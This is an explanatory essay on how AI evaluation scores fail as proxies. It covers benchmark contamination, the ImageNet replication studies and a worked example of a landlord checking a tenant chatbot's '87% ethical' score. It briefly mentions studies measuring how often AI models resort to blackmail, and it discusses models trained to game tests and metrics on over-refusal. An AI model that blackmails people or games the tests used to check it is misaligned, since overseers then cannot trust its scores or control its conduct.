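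OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) made a good case for explicit rules only seven months before the October update. Published rules help people tell whether odd behaviour is a mistake or something the company intended. They also make a model more predictable when it knows little about the user's situation, and they give evaluators a list of things to test. A more intelligent model still needs rules, because intelligence can't settle how to trade one value against another. If the only instruction is to "be helpful and safe", people have no specific limits to debate and the model has to set them itself.

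Rule-following is also much easier to check than good judgement. If a rule forbids stating lethal doses, a tester can read 1,000 replies and count the violations, and a second tester will get nearly the same number. If the model is supposed to use good judgement about doses, someone has to judge every reply, often with another language model. The judge's score is a proxy with its own errors, and developers who train on it face the same problem as with any other rubric. This is a strong reason to keep fixed rules for the most dangerous requests, where a wrong answer could kill someone, while a nurse who is wrongly refused can look elsewhere.

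In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching principles together with examples of good behaviour seemed most effective, so their evidence doesn't favour judgement alone. Their best test-like examples came from an AI that was also instructed to work within established rules, object openly if it thought a rule was unjust, and leave the final decision to humans.

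## How can a proxy failure be found and limited?

The Anthropic researchers who compared training methods by blackmail rates needed to know only which method worked better. A company that wants the trained model to handle its email needs to know how often the model will do something harmful there. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo (2026) calls a score used for the first purpose a compass and a score used for the second a certificate. A compass only has to rank models correctly, so a developer can use it to choose between two versions of a model even if both scores are ten points too high. A certificate has to justify trust in a model, so the level of the score matters too, because the best of ten chatbots may still be unfit for use.

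Koyejo thinks many arguments about whether benchmarks are "broken" come from mixing up these uses. Researchers defend benchmarks as a guide to progress, critics object to treating them as proof that a system is ready, and both can be right.

A misleading score also harms different people depending on how it is used. A developer misled by a score usually loses a training run, but a score that wrongly certifies a system usually hurts users who had no part in the testing. A company that distrusts a score can try the system on a small scale first. A regulator often can't, and companies will optimise for whatever threshold it writes into a rule.

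A score meant as a guide can become a certificate without anyone checking that it suits the new use. Manheim gives the example of a phonics check for young pupils in British schools. Its designers validated it for finding children who might struggle to read, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

### When the order survives

The best evidence that people can still use an inflated score as a guide comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to test their programs for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to build a new test of 10,000 photographs, then ran more than 60 existing programs on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs' ranking hardly changed. The table shows five of the programs,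 with their ranks in brackets.

| Program | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% (1st) | 72.2% (3rd) |
| NASNet | 82.5% (4th) | 72.2% (1st) |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% (21st) | 67.0% (21st) |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% (43rd) | 61.9% (44th) |
| AlexNet | 56.5% (64th) | 44.0% (64th) |

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, so the most accurate programs tended to lose slightly less than the others. They should have lost the most if researchers had mostly been fitting their programs to the old photographs.

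Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably just harder. They built three versions of the new test, all correctly labelled, and average accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020) later traced most of the fall in accuracy to how Recht's team had matched new photographs to old ones. The team had asked about ten people whether each photograph fitted its label, and chose new photographs with approval rates similar to those of the old ones. With so few people, some confusing photographs got high approval by luck, much as a mediocre chatbot can come first out of 20. After Engstrom's team corrected for this, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

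A second test may change the order of ethics scores more than it changed the order of the image programs. People mostly agree about whether a photograph shows a goldfish, so a second set of photographs tests much the same thing as the first, but a second set of moral dilemmas, labelled by different people, may favour different models. The image programs also ranged from 21% to 83% in accuracy on the original test, while competing chatbots may be only a few points apart, so a small error can reorder them. On a self-assessment form, the order depends partly on how candid each team is.

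The order can also change if some developers train for a test and others don't. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared how 47 public language models ranked on four well-known tests and on reworded versions of the same questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, so any advantage from having seen the questions was probably small or similar for every model. But when they added a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on the maths test, it fell 17 places on the reworded questions.

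*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found much less stable rankings. It compared rankings on a full set of 208 questions with rankings on 94 questions whose answers the models couldn't have seen in training. The correlation was only 0.53, and Claude Opus dropped from second place to ninth. Some of the difference is probably chance, since 94 questions can't reliably separate models of similar ability. None of these studies used an ethics test, so anyone ranking chatbots by an ethics score needs to check whether that ranking holds up.

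### Checking a score of "87% ethical"

Suppose a large landlord is considering a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent, repairs and eviction. The vendor reports that it is "87% ethical". The vendor's test has 600 questions that ask whether an action is acceptable, with 200 each on honesty, avoiding harm and fairness. The chatbot scored 95% on honesty, 88% on avoiding harm and 78% on fairness, for an average of 87%. The landlord can run six checks, starting with the one that takes the least work.

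**State the claim.** The vendor's figure fully supports the claim that the chatbot agreed with 87% of the test's labels. The landlord needs a different claim, such as "this chatbot will rarely give our tenants false, unfair or harmful advice". Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity, which here lead to different questions:

| Kind of validity | What the landlord would ask |
|---|---|
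| Content | Do the test questions cover eviction, debt, repairs and disability? |
| External | Would the result hold for hurried messages in several languages? |
| Criterion | Do chatbots with higher scores give tenants better advice? |
| Construct | Does the score reflect ethics, or mostly something else, such as reading ability? |
| Consequential | What will happen if people rely on the score, for instance by closing the telephone advice line? |

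On their account, evaluators always need to consider content and external validity. Criterion validity matters most when a score has to predict something observable, such as the quality of advice, and construct validity matters most when the claim is about something abstract, such as being ethical. If the vendor can't make a claim more specific than "ethical", the landlord can't tell what evidence would count against it.

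**A score can be compared with a trivial baseline.** A constant "unsafe" answer scored well on R-Judge. Similarly, if the correct answer is "not acceptable" for 80% of the questions in each part, a program that always gives this answer scores 80%. The chatbot would then have covered only 35% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, and its 78% on fairness would be below the baseline. If the correct answers were evenly split, the baseline would be 50% and the chatbot would have covered 74% of the distance, which would mean it can at least tell many acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

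Comparing a score with a different measure can reveal a proxy failure. The landlord could ask experienced housing advisers to read conversations from ten chatbots and rate each chatbot without knowing its test score. If the ratings and scores put the chatbots in a similar order, the test probably captures something that matters to tenants, although with only ten chatbots, a correlation below about 0.63 could easily be due to chance. If the orders differ, reading the conversations is the best way to find out why.

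Disagreement between two measures can also show that a system was trained for one of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that training on data from a site where users compare chatbots raised scores on that kind of comparison but had little or no effect on a separate knowledge test.

The second measure needs to be independent of the first. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) recall in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope with a misshapen mirror because the instruments that checked the mirror were badly calibrated and nobody made an effective independent check. If the housing advisers used the vendor's marking guide, their agreement with the vendor's score would be weak evidence.

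The landlord could have someone write 600 new questions in the same way, keep them from the vendor, and retest the chatbot on them. Suppose it scores 76%, a fall of 11 points. The margin of error on that fall is about four points, so chance can't easily explain it. But the ImageNet studies show that new questions may simply be harder.

Xiao and Cheng's method helps separate these explanations. They compare each model's drop in score on reworded questions with the drop of a model known not to have seen the originals. The comparison is needed because, on one of their tests, even models that hadn't seen the originals lost about 21 points. The landlord could therefore run an older chatbot, released before the vendor's test existed, on both sets. If its score drops by eight points, the vendor's chatbot has lost only three more, which could be chance. If its score doesn't drop at all, the vendor's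 chatbot has probably seen the original questions or been trained for them in some other way.

Rewording the questions would not be enough on its own to detect a proxy failure. Xiao and Cheng's check missed two of the eight models trained on the original questions and all eight trained on reworded versions. Comparing reworded questions with entirely new ones revealed the problem in the models trained on reworded versions.

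**One check is to vary the weights and wording.** If fairness counts for half and the other parts for a quarter each, the chatbot's score drops to about 85%. A rival with 84% on every part would overtake it if fairness counted for more than about 56%. The landlord would then have to decide how much fairness matters.

The landlord could also ask "Would this be wrong?" instead of "Is this acceptable?" If five wordings give scores from 79% to 88%, the published 87% is near the top of the range, perhaps because the vendor tried several wordings and chose one that scored well. *Position* (2026), a paper on how long evaluation results stay useful, argues that a score is valid only for the exact set-up that produced it. It recommends reporting every score with its subject, language and date.

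Checking real-world outcomes can reveal a proxy failure. The landlord could try the chatbot with volunteers and have advisers check 300 random conversations. Suppose 12 of them, or 4%, contain mistakes that could cost a tenant money or a home. With a sample that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 7%. If the chatbot handled 50,000 conversations a year, around 2,000 would contain such mistakes, though the true number could plausibly be from 1,200 to 3,400.

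Whether this is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. If the landlord's staff make similar mistakes in 6% of conversations, or tenants currently wait three weeks for an answer, the chatbot might be an improvement. Either way, the decision should rest on the 4% rather than the 87%, because the 4% describes advice to these tenants. Counting complaints would be easier, but tenants who believe wrong advice have no reason to complain.

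### Remedies and what they cost

Manheim suggests that designers try to game a measure before they use it. The landlord could give two engineers a week to raise the chatbot's test score without improving its advice. If they reach 95% by having it answer "not acceptable" whenever a question mentions money, the vendor could do the same. This exercise takes little work, though the engineers won't find every trick. Manheim also warns against adding a rule for every loophole. A school that pays teachers by classroom hours may discourage them from preparing lessons. But if it then requires set hours of preparation, good teachers can no longer decide how best to use their time.

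**Several separate metrics** make it harder to neglect what a single score leaves out. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, art and science don't affect it, and Manheim argues that even a crude measure of them would reduce the pressure to cut those classes. Gasser and colleagues give the example of hiring software, which could have separate measures of accuracy, of selection rates across groups, and of whether its performance holds for new kinds of applicants. Publishing separate scores for the tenants' chatbot would also let readers see that it scored 95% on honesty but only 78% on fairness.

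Each added metric is another target that can be gamed, so designers have to check it for tricks. Adding metrics also achieves little if one trick raises them all. It works best when a trick that raises one metric lowers another. For example, a model that refuses more requests may score better on a test of refusal but worse on a test of over-refusal. When metrics conflict, people have to decide how to weigh them, which they would not have to do with a single score.

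**Secret or rotating tests** make it harder to prepare for particular questions. Manheim notes that secrecy becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded, so it works best if testers use a test once and then replace it, as schools do with exam papers. However, secrecy reduces accountability. If nobody outside the testing company can read the labels, tenants can't object to one that treats a late-night eviction as acceptable.

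Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose that organisers keep the tasks secret until developers have submitted a final version of each model, run every model under the same conditions, and then publish the tasks and scoring code. Organisers would publish a digital fingerprint of the tasks before the test so that anyone could check afterwards that nobody had changed them. Because each developer would submit only one version, nobody could test many and report the best. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, companies tested up to 27 private versions of a model before releasing one.

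Temporary secrecy answers most of the accountability objection, since outsiders eventually see everything and can dispute the result. It is less useful to someone already harmed by a decision. Organisers also have to write new tasks for every round, which costs money and makes it hard to compare scores from year to year.

There is little evidence that keeping a test secret keeps it useful. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that 29 were largely saturated, meaning the leading models' scores were too close to tell apart. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private. Saturation is also different from gaming, so this result doesn't show that secret questions fail to prevent gaming.

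**Random audits** suit forms that people fill in themselves. Suppose 40 teams complete an ethics questionnaire and four of them exaggerate. An auditor who checks five forms at random has a 43% chance of picking at least one of the four, and checking ten raises the chance to 70%. Honest teams lose some time, and the auditor needs enough expertise to recognise an exaggeration. Manheim also suggests choosing the weights of a composite score at random, because teams gain less from gaming the score when nobody knows which parts will count most. But a team that loses a contract because of a random weight will reasonably feel cheated. Random audits seem fairer, since every team faces the same standard even though only some are audited.

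An organisation can also reward teams for meeting a standard instead of for maximising their score. This reduces the pressure to reach very high scores, but it can shift the pressure to the threshold. Manheim cites a claim that when regulators capped flight crews' working hours, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible.

**Expiry dates** stop people from relying on old results. *Position* proposes that after a set date, a score should count as "uncertain, not disproved" until someone repeats the test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cautions that a result's age alone isn't enough to decide how much to discount it. It recommends asking which part of a conclusion depends on the system being current. A finding that a test has wrong labels can stay true for years, but a chatbot's refusal rate can change overnight when the developer updates the model. The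 landlord's certificate should therefore expire when the vendor changes the underlying model, or on a fixed date if that comes first. Manheim likewise recommends a regular review date and a list of events that trigger an earlier review. Repeated testing costs a small vendor as much as a large one, so strict expiry rules could drive small vendors out of the market.

**Monitoring after release** can reveal failures that no test anticipated. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that methods for monitoring released systems lag well behind methods for testing them beforehand. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The main drawback of monitoring is that it usually finds harm only after it has happened. It may also involve staff reading tenants' private conversations.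 Monitoring figures can also become targets, since a vendor could reduce complaints by making the complaint button harder to find.

**Review by affected people** can catch problems that experts don't think to measure. Gasser and colleagues want reviewers to ask regularly who is being harmed, what would count as evidence of failure, and who has the right to raise the question. A group of tenants might notice that the chatbot correctly explains how to appeal against eviction but never mentions that free legal help exists, which none of the 600 test questions would reveal. However, the tenants who volunteer may not be those most at risk of eviction, and a landlord can consult them and then ignore them. Paying tenants to take part and requiring the landlord to answer their objections in writing would help with both problems.

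### Is decay inevitable?

Gasser and colleagues go further than most supporters of these remedies. They argue that every metric decays "under sufficient optimization pressure", so every major evaluation framework should expire unless someone shows that it still works. They want institutions whose main job is to review the tools used for oversight. When a test fails, these institutions would replace it and investigate why people had thought it was good enough. The management theorist Chris Argyris called this kind of questioning double-loop learning.

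ImageNet is evidence against the claim that benchmarks inevitably decay. After almost a decade of intense competition, gains on the original test still came with gains at least as large on new photographs. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but a difference this small could be due to chance. Some old benchmarks, especially ones written by experts, still showed differences between the leading models. When every model gets full marks on a sound test, the models may have mastered the task.

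The phrase "sufficient optimization pressure" also makes the claim hard to refute, because if a metric survives ten years of competition, the claim's defenders can always say the pressure wasn't sufficient. Manheim, who has studied these failures for years, denies that metrics are "doomed to eventually fail" and thinks careful design can prevent many of the problems.

The practical advice from Gasser and colleagues holds despite these objections, because it only requires decay to be fairly common and hard to predict. Under those conditions, it makes sense to check every benchmark regularly, even if some never decay. They also list useful warning signs: sudden saturation, shrinking gaps between the best systems, evidence of contamination, and benchmark scores that improve while real-world results don't. Saturation and shrinking gaps can also mean that the systems have become good at the task.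 A growing difference between scores and real-world results is harder to explain that way, but detecting it requires monitoring those results.

### Can people tick these boxes too?

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critiques of benchmarks and concluded that benchmarks need the same scrutiny as the models they test. But that scrutiny can also become a formality. The vendor of the tenants' chatbot could truthfully report carrying out all six checks even if it had done them badly. It might have used a coin toss as the trivial baseline, which scores 50%, when always answering "not acceptable" scores 80%. It might have made the held-out questions easier than the originals, or chosen a second measure with the same faults as the first. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that no single checklist can settle whether a claim is valid.

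Asking the vendor for results instead of ticks makes a proxy failure easier to find. If the vendor has to publish the baseline's score, both sets of questions and the chatbot's answers, a sceptical reader can try a better baseline or spot the easy questions. The check is stronger if the landlord chooses the baseline and someone with no financial interest in the result writes the new questions. A vendor could still run 20 retests privately and publish only the best one, which is a good reason for the landlord to run at least one itself.

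The landlord's advisers may themselves need checking, and so may the people who check them. Manheim says the effort should match the importance of the measure and the likelihood that people will manipulate it. A chatbot that recommends paint colours needs hardly any of these checks, while one that advises people facing eviction needs most of them. Manheim also accepts that it is sometimes better to abandon a metric. If nobody can connect the 87% to anything that happens to tenants, the landlord could drop the number and pay advisers to read more conversations instead.
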